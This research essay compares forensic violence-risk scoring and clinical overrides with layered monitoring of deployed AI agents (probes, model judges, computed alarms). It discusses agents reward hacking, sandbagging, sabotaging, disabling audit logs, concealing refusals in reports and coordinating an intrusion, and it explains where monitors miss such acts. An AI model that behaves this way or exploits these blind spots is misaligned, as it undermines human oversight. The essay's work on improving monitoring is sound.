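Under the HCR-20 manual, evaluators should not add up the items, but researchers often do. Challinor and colleagues examined 206 HCR-20 papers. Of the 191 that used version 2, 92% analysed scores and only 21% looked at the final risk judgement. Of the 21 that used version 3, one studied the formulation and none studied the scenarios or the management plan. Only one of the 206 papers tested whether using the tool reduced violence. A review that reports that SPJ matches actuarial prediction may therefore be comparing one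 summed score with another. There is hardly any evidence on how well the steps that distinguish the psychologist's assessment from a score predict violence.

Chevalier compared the two directly in 69 samples, covering 10,871 people, that had both a total of the added-up item scores and the assessor's final rating for the same assessments. On average, the final ratings were about as accurate as the totals, with AUCs of 0.701 and 0.698, and the two differed significantly in only eight samples. Individual studies varied a lot (in one Dutch study the final rating reached 0.86 and the total 0.59), and an earlier review of sexual violence tools had found final ratings clearly weaker than totals.

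Chevalier also tested whether the final rating contained any information that the total missed. Some researchers had already reported such a test, but they may have done so mainly when the result was favourable, so she requested unpublished data from the others. In models that included both measures, the final rating still predicted the outcome, with an odds ratio of 1.96. Among people with the same total, those with a higher rating had roughly twice the odds of the outcome. The evaluators had therefore picked up useful information that was missing from the total. Since their ratings alone predicted no better than the total, they must also have lost some of the information it contained.

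One way to apply this result could be to use both methods. The prison service in the Australian state of Victoria already uses a version of the HCR-20 in two stages, according to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*. Staff first add up the ten historical items from a woman's file, and she gets the full assessment only if she has at least 8 points out of 20. An AI developer could similarly use a quick sum to choose sessions and a structured review to decide what to do about them.

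All the accuracy figures above may be too high. Palo Alto University reports that a further analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel found that studies by a tool's own designers gave results about twice as good as independent studies did. (The measure can't be the AUC, since twice 0.72 is more than 1, so it is presumably something like an odds ratio.) Tool designers co-wrote 25 studies, none of which disclosed a conflict of interest. Designers may simply use their tools more carefully than other people do, but even then a hospital that buys a tool will get the lower accuracy found in independent studies.

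In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues avoided the problem in their main analysis by pooling only independent tests with at least 100 patients. For violence after discharge, the AUC was 0.69 for version 2 of the HCR-20, 0.69 for the VRAG and 0.64 for the Static-99. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 predicted violence at least as well alone (0.72, from three studies) as all 20 together. This counts slightly against SPJ, because the other ten items include most of what a clinician can change.

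The revised VRAG does about as well as the original. Au and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 3,932 participants and found AUCs of 0.72 for violent reoffending, 0.71 for any reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. But two studies tested it on violence inside hospitals, and neither found that it predicted this violence. Au and colleagues rated all 15 studies at high risk of bias, and Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of their 50 the same way. Very few studies in either review reported calibration, even though the main advantage of an actuarial tool over an SPJ tool is that it attaches a probability to each score.

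For someone designing an AI monitor, the tie between the methods probably matters more than the exact figures. The tie gives no reason to expect a reviewer's structured judgement to rank sessions better than the sum of her own ratings. The reasons to use her judgement are the explanation and the precautions that come with it.

### The broken leg

Many agencies let staff change the risk level a score has assigned if they disagree with it. This is called an *override*.

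Meehl himself supplied the best argument for letting judgement overrule a score. In the version in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema. His clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account, so it would be silly to stick to 90%.

Meehl's usual remedy, adding the new fact to the table, doesn't work well here because too few people in any data set will have broken a leg that week for anyone to estimate the effect. An estimate is also unnecessary, because the fact is certain and plainly prevents the outcome. Helmus gives two examples from sexual offending that come close to this standard: a man who tells the evaluator that he plans to reoffend, and a man with severe mobility impairments.

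The coding agent's session could contain similar facts. The company's score puts the chance of a serious incident within 90 days at 3%. The reviewer would be right to ignore that figure if she learned that the security team had staged the session as a drill, with a fake database and a planted credential. She would also be right to ignore it if she found a file in which the agent had written itself instructions for switching off the logs next time.

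### What happens when staff overrule the score

In practice, overrides usually make predictions worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the original risk levels had an AUC of 0.674 for those people, and the changed levels had an AUC of 0.593. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the changes lost nearly half of the score's advantage over chance.

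Part of that drop may come from blanket policies rather than judgements of individual cases. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under supervision by US federal probation officers. A 15-item score sorted them into four risk levels, and officers overrode the level for 10.6% of them, almost always upwards. Nearly half of these overrides applied a policy that let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sexual offence. Officers put 93% of that group in the top level. The group's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, as expected when almost everyone in it has the same risk level.

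The discretionary overrides are a better test of judgement. For each one, the officer had to write a full justification and a supervisor had to approve it. The AUC still fell from 0.67 to 0.63. This table shows how many of these 13,228 people were at each level before and after the override, and what share had a new arrest within two years.

| Risk level | New arrest, level by score | New arrest, level after override | People, level by score | People, level after override |
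|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

Almost all of the 5,169 people at low/moderate after the override had been raised from low. Their arrest rate was 7.6%, close to the 7.4% for everyone who started at low and well below the 20.6% for people whose own scores had put them at low/moderate. The result was similar at the top level. Using Cohen and colleagues' counts of how many people moved between levels, we can estimate that about 21.5% of those at "high" would have had a new arrest if the size of the increase had been unrelated to how people behaved. The actual figure was 21.7%. The officers' decisions about how far to raise each person therefore seem to have contained almost no information about who would be arrested.

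Another possible explanation is that the people whose risk level officers raised really were more dangerous, but stayed out of trouble because officers supervise high-risk people more closely. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the changed levels. That argument doesn't work. Both columns describe the same 13,228 people, so the total would be the same whatever effect supervision had. A better reply is that supervision would have had to cancel out the extra danger almost exactly, at more than one level. That seems unlikely, but the data can't exclude it.

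Asking staff to override scores sparingly doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people in a Canadian jurisdiction that had trained its staff on this research and asked them to override rarely. Staff changed 237 risk levels, or 6.5%, and lowered more than they raised. Cohen and colleagues and Helmus both report that accuracy still fell. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where staff overrode 7% of risk levels, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

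A committee's judgement can also predict worse than a score. In Minnesota, a committee of a prison warden, a police representative, a treatment specialist, a caseworker and a victims' advocate assigns a risk level to people leaving prison after sexual offences. Its members can see the actuarial score and anything else they consider relevant. Helmus describes a study of 441 people released in 2012, in which the score was strongly related to new arrests for sexual offences but the committee's risk level had little or no relation to them.

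### Real exceptions and imagined ones

Some cases do involve a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overruling the score, but people who look for such facts make predictions less accurate. Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained why in 1989, as quoted by CogSci Summaries: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'."

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, includes a simple model that helps explain this. A tool's prediction depends only on the recorded facts, *X*. A judge's prediction depends on *X*, on relevant facts *U* that nobody recorded, and on noise *ε*, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. The broken leg is part of *U*. A judge can't directly feel the difference between *U* and *ε*, because both produce a sense that the case is special.

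The Brier score shows how many imagined exceptions a reviewer can afford. For a group in which a share *q* of cases turn out badly, the average penalty for forecasting *p* can be rewritten as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so an override improves the score only if the true rate among the overridden cases is closer to the new forecast than to the old one.

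Suppose the score gives a set of sessions a 3% chance of an incident and a reviewer raises some of them to 50%. Her overrides improve the forecasts only if more than 26.5% of those sessions, the midpoint between the two forecasts, lead to an incident. If the sessions she is right to raise have an 80% chance of an incident and the others have a 3% chance, more than about three in ten of her overrides must be right. If only one in four is right, she makes the forecasts worse, though she will probably remember the one she got right better than the three she got wrong.

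A company might reasonably choose to review many harmless sessions to avoid missing one escalation. But lowering the score's threshold would also send more sessions to review, so here too structured judgement and the score should be compared at equal numbers of referrals.

Helmus suggests several reasons why people see so many exceptions. One is that the new fact often overlaps with what the score already counts. Evaluators in court often argue that the Static-99R underestimates a man's risk because he has had more victims than his convictions show. But men convicted of sexual offences typically report between two and ten times as many victims as their records show. The men whose reoffending produced the Static-99R's rates presumably had undetected victims too, so the rates already reflect them. Cohen and colleagues found a similar overlap. The most common reason officers gave for a discretionary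 override was substance abuse, in 25% of cases, and the federal score already includes substance abuse.

A person reviewing AI sessions could easily make the same mistake. She may find it sinister that the coding agent left the refusal out of its report, but the score already includes a point for that omission, and all 400 of the earlier sessions behind the 3% had it too.

Reviewers also disagree about which cases are exceptional. Helmus cites a study of override decisions in which agreement between evaluators was close to chance, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When officers disagree this much, their overrides can't predict much. Feelings about the offence also affect overrides. In a Canadian study of more than 26,000 people, staff overrode the score for 35% of those with sexual offences and 15% of the others, and the overrides reduced accuracy more for those with sexual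 offences.

These results seem hard to reconcile with Chevalier's finding that final SPJ ratings add information to a total. Part of the explanation may be that SPJ evaluators rate everybody, whereas reviewers override a score only when they feel strongly enough to object. Chevalier's models also kept the total and added the rating to it, but an override replaces the score's level with the reviewer's. A judgement can therefore add useful information to a score and still be a bad replacement for it. Helmus similarly advises evaluators never to adjust an actuarial result but to give their own opinion separately, "sparingly and with humility".

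### Predicting, beating people and helping them decide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people make better decisions with it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, though people often treat them as the same.

The evidence on prediction is fairly good. Six tools that US courts use before trial had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, similar to those of the violence tools.

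Comparisons with people are more mixed, partly because they are hard to make. A court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) got around much of it by using cases that the courts had assigned at random to strict and lenient judges. Defendants released by the lenient judges showed how similar defendants jailed by the strict judges would have behaved. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, following the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. As with Goldberg's psychologists, a model trained to copy the judges also did better than the judges themselves. But another study found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score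 that many courts use, produced more false positives than judges did on their own.

Results so far on whether these tools improve decisions are disappointing. In the first randomised trial in a working court, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. In a laboratory study, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

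Some judges do overrule a score well, though. Angelova and colleagues (2025) compared 62 judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an address outside the state, which is weak evidence of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The result is only suggestive because the study had so few judges, but it fits the model, since some people are better than others at telling *U* from *ε*.

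In AI monitoring, a good AUC for an activation probe shows only that the probe ranks sessions well. The probe may rank sessions better than the company's engineers do and still change nothing if the engineers close most of the flags it raises.

### What an override rule would have to record

A company could allow overrides on a trial basis and check whether they help. The forensic studies suggest what it would need to record, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on AI monitors.

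It would need the original score and risk level, stored where the reviewer can't alter them, and the versions of the model and the score. It would also need the reviewer's new level as a probability, not just a label such as "high", so that the company can check whether outcomes in the overridden sessions were closer to the old forecast or the new one. For some sessions, the reviewer should give her probability before she sees the score, so that the company can test her rating as an addition to the score, as Chevalier did, and not only as a replacement for it.

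Reviewers should give a specific fact as the reason for an override, such as "the security team staged this session", and say whether the score already counts it. Federal officers also had to give reasons, and their overrides still failed. But written reasons would let the company see later whether overrides based on a checkable fact do better than those based on an impression. Recording the reviewer's name would show whether some people override well, and sending a sample of sessions to two reviewers separately would show whether they agree on what counts as exceptional.

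The company also has to record what it did next and follow every session for the same period, whether or not anybody overrode the score. If it shuts an agent down immediately after every upward override, nobody can see whether the reviewer was right. A court can't easily avoid this problem, but a company can borrow Kleinberg's method by assigning sessions to reviewers at random. If strict reviewers restrict many more agents than lenient ones, the company can use the agents that lenient reviewers leave running to estimate what the restricted agents would have done.

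Most of the forensic evidence on overrides concerns people whose risk level staff raised. Helmus notes preliminary evidence that lowering a level may sometimes improve accuracy, but there were too few such cases to be sure. In AI monitoring, most overrides could easily be downward. A reviewer who sees only flagged sessions spends most of her day dismissing flags, and each dismissal lowers the level that the score assigned. The studies provide little evidence about whether she will do this well. To find out, the company would have to keep following the sessions she dismissed. To learn about upward overrides, it would also have to show her some sessions that the score did not flag.

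Large overrides are much easier to check than small ones. If a reviewer raises the estimated risk for 20 sessions from 3% to 50%, she predicts about ten incidents and the score predicts fewer than one, so the count after 90 days will show which was closer. If she raises the risk for 200 sessions from 3% to 6%, she predicts 12 incidents and the score predicts six. Either count could occur by chance whichever prediction is better, so it might take years to learn whether her small adjustments were worth making.

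## How do today's monitors of deployed models combine warning signs?

AI developers mostly use scores and slower methods in sequence, whereas forensic work usually treats the score and the expert as rival ways to make the final judgement about the same person. A quick score checks every record, and slower methods check whatever it flags, much as prison staff in Victoria use a quick sum to decide who gets a full assessment. Developers have an even stronger reason to work this way, because no staff could read all the records. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a post by a company that studies what goes on inside AI models, mentions an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person about 20,000 working years.

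### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that monitors AI activity inside the company. The system has four automated layers followed by a human response, and is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. The table compares each layer with the methods from the forensic debate.

| Layer | Component | Closest method |
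|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Mechanical rule, and actuarial if past outcomes determine the threshold |
| 1 | Model-based reviewer | Unstructured judgement, unless it has to rate a set list of factors |
| 2 | Investigative agent | Unstructured judgement, with freedom to gather more evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Unstructured judgement, unless a fixed procedure governs it |
| Last | Human response | Unstructured or structured judgement, depending on whether people use a guide |

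Suppose a system like this monitors the coding agent's session (the details are invented). When the agent picks up the deployment script's credential, a probe's score rises above the threshold, and the session passes to a model that reads the transcript and finds that the final report omits the refusal. An investigating agent then opens the configuration file, checks who is allowed to use the credential, and searches for other sessions that used it. A broader investigation checks other teams' deployments for the same behaviour. Finally, an engineer decides whether to withdraw the credential.

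The later steps gather new evidence as well as combining it. If the investigating agent is right more often than the probe, this may only be because the agent has seen the configuration file. Unless the layers have the same information, a layered system's own records can't show which layer combines signs better.

People usually make the final judgement. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes AI monitors that work offline, meaning that they check an agent's actions after it has carried them out. Reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. This review stage seems the natural place for structured professional judgement.

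If a session reaches a person only when every layer passes it on, the layers are effectively combining signs with an "and" rule. Suppose each of three layers passes on 90% of the true cases it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one harmless session in 1,000 will reach a person, but the layers will also drop about 27% of the true cases. Even an excellent investigator at layer 2 can't recover a session that the probe dropped at layer 0. The first layer should therefore have a low threshold for passing sessions on, and the later layers should dismiss most of the harmless sessions.

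To estimate how much the first layer misses, a developer also has to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose a probe checks a million sessions and flags 50,000, of which 3,000 turn out to be true cases. Reviewers also read 1,000 of the 950,000 unflagged sessions and find two more true cases. This suggests that the probe missed about 1,900 true cases, which would make its sensitivity about 61%. Because the estimate is based on just two cases, the number missed could easily be a few hundred or several thousand.

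OpenAI's listed methods for evaluating the system include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits matter because the other tests depend on cases people have already found or thought of. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action. A monitor could catch all of these and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include.

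### Probes and judges against misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use two-stage systems to catch people who try to misuse their models, for example to get help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A probe checks all the traffic, and a language model then checks only what the probe flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, summarises papers by both companies on these systems.

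The probe also has to combine signs, because it scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and a text can have thousands of them. Averaging the scores works badly on long texts. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are part of a harmful request and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.054, hardly different from the 0.05 of a harmless text. Taking the highest score would avoid this problem, but then one odd token could set off the alarm.

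Both companies compromise by averaging scores over short stretches of text. Google DeepMind's best probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which is 0.9 for the invented text. On real long inputs containing harmful requests, standard averaging probes missed 99% of the requests and DeepMind's missed 3%, although it hadn't been trained on any long inputs. Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens at a time, so a single score of 0.9 among scores of 0.05 comes out at about 0.10. When Anthropic removed this smoothing, attacks succeeded roughly three times as often.

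These results are an exception to Dawes's advice that adding up the signs is usually good enough. The students and patients in his examples each had the same ten or so factors, whereas a record of agent activity can be any length, and most of it is irrelevant. The company's points score for the coding agent avoids this problem because it depends on whether each sign occurred at all. A score based on the share of steps that looked suspicious would be badly affected, since an agent that used a stolen credential once in 500 steps could get a very low score.

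In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with one from a separate language model trained to classify harmful exchanges. The weights are 0.55 and 0.45, close to the equal weights that Dawes defended. The combination let fewer attacks through than either method alone, because the two made somewhat different mistakes.

The whole system refuses about 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous version, and uses one fortieth of the computing power of a language model that checks everything. If all the refusals come from the second stage, that stage clears about 99% of what the probe flagged. In forensic terms, it almost always overrides the score downwards, apparently well. But unlike the probation officers, it adds its assessment to the score instead of replacing the score.

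Judgement did even worse in Google DeepMind's comparison. Probes matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the judge on only 8% of the traffic also produced fewer errors than using it on everything. This may be because the judge sometimes raises false alarms on obviously harmless requests, and fewer of those requests reached it.

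The two systems show that a score followed by a judge can work well for detection when there are plenty of labelled examples, but it is doubtful how far this applies to precursors. A request for help with a weapon is itself what the monitor is meant to find, and a developer can collect or write thousands of examples to train a probe. Nobody has that many recorded escalations with the minor oddities that came before them.

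### What a probe picks up

Goodfire applied probes to misbehaviour by the agents themselves. It studied three of the most capable models with public weights (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents. Between 50% and 96% of attempts involved reward hacking, which included copying solutions from memory against instructions and reasoning about the hidden tests that would grade the work.

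To find the internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, Goodfire's researchers started from simple made-up coding examples. Their method, known as difference in means, takes a model's average internal activity on one set of examples and subtracts its average activity on a contrasting set. The result is a list of weights:

*w* = average activity when cheating − average activity when not cheating

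The monitor scores a new record by multiplying each part of the AI model's internal activity by its weight and adding up the results. This is a linear model of the kind Dawes wrote about, with internal activity in place of test scores. It is arguably an "improper" one, because the weights come from a simple subtraction rather than a search for the best predictor.

The researchers then checked what the signal meant by finding the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in an image in order to cheat. These examples suggest that the signal is related to gaming a measure and isn't an accident of the training examples. But the texts only describe cheating, so an agent that summarises a report on exam fraud might activate the same signal. The developer should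 therefore test the probe both on ordinary harmless sessions and on harmless sessions about dishonesty.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning, and that the probes still work well outside their training data. The first finding is a better argument for using both methods together, as Anthropic's combined second stage does, than for choosing probes over language models. Showing that probes are better overall would also require counting the cases that only the language models caught and comparing false alarms.

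The high rate of reward hacking also makes it hard to use as a precursor. If at least half of all attempts contain it, referring every case would overwhelm reviewers, and the sign would barely distinguish one agent from another. A monitor would need to distinguish among kinds of reward hacking. Tampering with the grader, for example, seems much more likely to lead to an escalation than copying a remembered solution.

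### Judges on the same records

The benchmark by Quan and colleagues directly compares six model judges, though it doesn't include a probe. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 and was right about 93% of the records. The violence tools in the forensic reviews had AUCs of around 0.7, but they were predicting future violence rather than detecting misconduct in existing records, so the gap is weak evidence about the quality of the methods.

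Results varied widely between the benchmark's sources, which the overall averages don't show. Six of its eleven public datasets supplied the records for this test. Two of those six, MALT and TRACE, contain records of agents that use tools over many turns, like the coding agent. The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two sources than on the other four, and their sensitivity was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. They thus did worse on the records that most resemble real agent monitoring. Quan and colleagues warn that the sources also differ in length, task and type of cheating, so nobody can say which difference was responsible.

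Real monitoring may be harder still. The researchers left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, and an agent working for several hours can produce far more than that.

Combining records from different sources can also distort the AUC. Some comparisons then pair a blatant cheat from one source with an obviously honest answer from another, which even a poor judge can rank correctly. When the AUC is calculated separately for each source and averaged, Qwen's drops from 0.962 to 0.943. GPT-5 Nano's rises from 0.817 to 0.857, probably because a score of 60 meant different things in different sources, which made its rankings less accurate across sources than within them. A company that monitors both a coding agent and a customer service agent could have the same problem if it used one threshold for both.

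Giving every monitor the fullest possible record is not a safe default, because extra information can make some monitors worse. When Quan and colleagues removed the "thinking" from the records, the AUC of Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but the AUC of a much smaller Qwen model rose from 0.779 to 0.849. Apparently the larger model could use the thinking, but the smaller one was distracted by it.

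The strongest judges also gave most honest records a score near 0 and most cheating ones a score near 100. Such scores work well when every record is clearly honest or clearly cheating. They help less with precursors, which are ambiguous by definition, because a reviewer with time for 50 sessions needs to know which doubtful ones to read first.

Even a judge that catches nearly all misbehaviour can leave reviewers with many false alarms to check. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs. But there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a positive predictive value of 40%. Models caught only 71% to 81% of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, and all of those cases were synthetic.

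None of these comparisons includes an equivalent of structured professional judgement. The closest evidence is a finding by Arike and colleagues, cited by Quan and colleagues, that monitoring can work better when one step extracts the relevant evidence and another evaluates it than when a judge gets the whole record at once. The two-step method separates collecting evidence from combining it, as Einhorn's study of biopsies did.

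### A computed alarm against model judges

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a formula and model judges. In the study, groups of AI agents exchanged messages before making decisions. In one task, they prepared a software update and had to keep audit logging on. In the other, they handled requests for refunds and data exports, which they could approve only after an independent check. The agents broke the logging rule in 503 of 2,400 decisions and the approval rule in none of 1,800.

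A monitor had to predict each violation just before it happened. Chidichimo compared a computed alarm with three language models that received the same messages and the policy. The study's "precision" is another name for positive predictive value (PPV). In the first column of figures, each method flags about 12% of decisions, which is the share that were actually violations. For the other two columns, Chidichimo set the thresholds on neutral episodes and applied them to episodes in which the agents were under pressure or had an incentive to break the rule.

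| Monitor | PPV, flagging at the base rate | PPV, threshold carried over | Sensitivity, threshold carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed alarm | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 100% | 1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 81% | 66% |
| Fable 5.1, refusals left out | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Fable 5.1, refusals count as flags | 25% | 28% | 27% |

If each method raised about 500 flags, about ten of the alarm's would be wrong, compared with about 140 of GPT-6 Astra's. The comparison is fair in that both methods flag equally often, but the alarm had information the judges lacked. It used the probability that a model would take a particular action, which Chidichimo calculated from the model's weights. The judges had to guess from the conversation what the agent would do.

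The result therefore shows that a model's own probabilities are very informative, but not that a formula combines signs better than a judge. Testing that would require giving the judges the probability too. The alarm also works only for an action somebody has specified in advance, such as switching off logging, and it sounds immediately before the action. It couldn't have warned anyone that the coding agent might do something much worse the next month.

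The language models' PPV, the share of their flags that were correct, rose from about 75% when they had to predict the agent's action to about 100% when they saw the action it had taken. The tasks and the kind of monitor were the same, so the gap is a measure of the difference between prediction and detection.

In the last two columns, all of GPT-6 Astra's flags were correct, but it caught only 1% of the violations, so a company that looked only at its perfect PPV would be badly misled. It had ranked decisions reasonably well in the first comparison, so its scores were probably lower in the new episodes, with nearly all of them falling below the old threshold.

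Fable's results depend on how the company handles refusals. Fable refused to judge 649 of the 4,200 requests, more than the number of violations. Its PPV was 76% with refusals left out and 25% with every refusal counted as a warning. Leaving them out means nobody has checked 15% of the decisions, so a real system would need another monitor for those cases.

### Signs that matter only in combination

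Chidichimo's main subject is a difficulty that simple points scores don't deal with. Messages that are harmless individually can together lead an agent to break a rule. The study measures how strongly a set of messages *S* supports an action by the log-odds *h*(*S*) of the agent taking it. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher values mean higher probabilities. If *M* is the full set of messages, each message *i* gets two scores:

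necessity: *δ*ᵢ = *h*(*M*) − *h*(*M* without *i*)

sufficiency: *s*ᵢ = *h*(*i* alone) − *h*(no messages)

A message's necessity is how much support disappears when you remove it, and its sufficiency is how much support it provides alone. The invented figures below show how the two measures differ for two messages, A and B, that encourage an agent to switch off logging.

| Messages the agent sees | Log-odds if either is enough | Log-odds if both are needed |
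|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) |
| A only | 2 (88%) | −2 (12%) |
| B only | 2 (88%) | −2 (12%) |
| Both | 2.2 (90%) | 2 (88%) |

If either message alone is enough, A's sufficiency is 5 but its necessity is only 0.2, because B is enough without it. If both are needed, A's necessity is 4 and its sufficiency is 1. Someone who tested only necessity, by removing one message at a time, would conclude that two redundant messages were both unimportant.

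Of the 485 violations in the agents' own conversations that qualified for this analysis, 61% had redundant support, 5% needed several messages jointly, and 17% combined the two patterns (for example, message A together with either B or C). Removing the single most necessary message from the redundant conversations still left a violation rate of 93%. Across all 485 cases, removing the group of messages that Chidichimo's method selected cut the rate from 98% to 9%.

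A points score can handle either pattern alone, but no single threshold suits both. If each message counts for one point, a threshold of 1 suits messages that are each enough on their own, and a threshold of 2 suits messages that are enough only together. By analogy, a company that knows two warning signs are serious only in combination should list the combination as a separate sign. For example, a coding agent routinely reads refusal messages and opens configuration files, but it is not routine for it to open a configuration file in search of a credential just after a refusal.

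Chidichimo also compared the method with a strong language model that read the transcript and picked out all the supporting messages. Where the two could be compared, the computed method reduced violations by the same amount with half as many deletions. The comparison was uneven, because the language model had to list every supporting message while the computed method looked for the smallest group worth removing. The language model might have deleted fewer messages if it had also been asked for the smallest group.

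The computed method also does not assess whether an action is wrong, so someone still has to judge which decisions to interfere with. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, removing the messages it selected cut mistaken votes against the original innocent player from 89% to 39%, but it also cut correct votes against the original impostor from 92% to 54%.

### What open-ended reading adds

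All these scores and alarms are designed to detect something a person defined beforehand. An Anthropic experiment, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, gives some idea of what they can miss. Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work related to Anthropic, one blatantly and two subtly. A human auditor examined these three and two normal models with the help of an automated auditing agent, without knowing which were saboteurs, and identified all five correctly within two hours.

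Working alone, the automated agent flagged only the blatant saboteur. It had produced incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its overall statistics and summaries obscured them. This is the same mistake as averaging a probe's scores over a long text, but with whole transcripts instead of tokens. The auditor succeeded by reading individual transcripts with high scores, so the scores helped in choosing what to read, and the harm came from averaging them afterwards. The test was small, though, and the saboteurs did not try to hide.

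Reading conversations can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody has listed. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method based on users' responses. Users tend to show, consciously or not, when a model has failed to help them. Reasoning models read the conversations, interpret these reactions and work out what went wrong. According to OpenAI, this can identify misbehaviour even when users don't realise anything is wrong.

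A user might repeat a request in simpler words, or thank the agent and then undo its changes. Either reaction gives a reviewer a reason to look for a problem, though it doesn't show what the problem is. If the same problem turns up repeatedly, the company can add it to its list of warning signs and search for it with a score that takes little compute, much as researchers turned the neonatal nurses' intuitions into a set of cues.

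The method depends on the failure affecting the user. The person who asked the coding agent to repair the data job got a working job and a tidy report, and would probably have been delighted. Users' reactions are therefore better for finding unhelpful or confusing behaviour than for finding misconduct that produces good results.

Open-ended reading is also expensive and usually comes late. In July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, hundreds of AI agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated after the intrusion. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse them.

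No method of combining signs can prevent an incident if no monitor checks the activity while there is still time to act. A company might therefore do better with a mediocre monitor on every deployment than with an excellent one on only some. If true cases are spread evenly across deployments, a probe that catches 60% of them in every deployment finds more than a judge that catches 95% in half the deployments.

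## Do warning signs predict serious misbehaviour?

Most of today's monitors look for misconduct already under way. To treat a minor oddity as a precursor, a company needs different evidence. It must show that serious misbehaviour follows sessions with the oddity more often than sessions without it. Specialists who try to prevent terrorist attacks need the same kind of evidence for their warning signs, and attacks are far rarer than the violence that the HCR-20 and the VRAG cover.

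### Signs collected from attackers

The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy designed one of their tools, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. Eight of its 18 items are near-term warning behaviours:

- preparing an attack (*pathway*)
- growing preoccupation with a person or cause (*fixation*)
- seeing oneself as a soldier or as the heir of earlier attackers (*identification*)
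- a first act of violence to test one's own capacity for it (*novel aggression*)
- a sudden increase in activity related to the target (*energy burst*)
- telling somebody else about the plan (*leakage*)
- a sense that only violence is left (*last resort*)
- a direct threat to the target or the police

The other ten are longer-term characteristics: a personal grievance with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form intimate relationships, mental disorder, inventiveness, and past criminal violence. A cluster of these is a reason to keep watching someone, but even one near-term behaviour is a reason to step in. By analogy, a coding agent's wide permissions would be a longer-term characteristic, and looking up how to switch off the logs would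 be a near-term warning behaviour.

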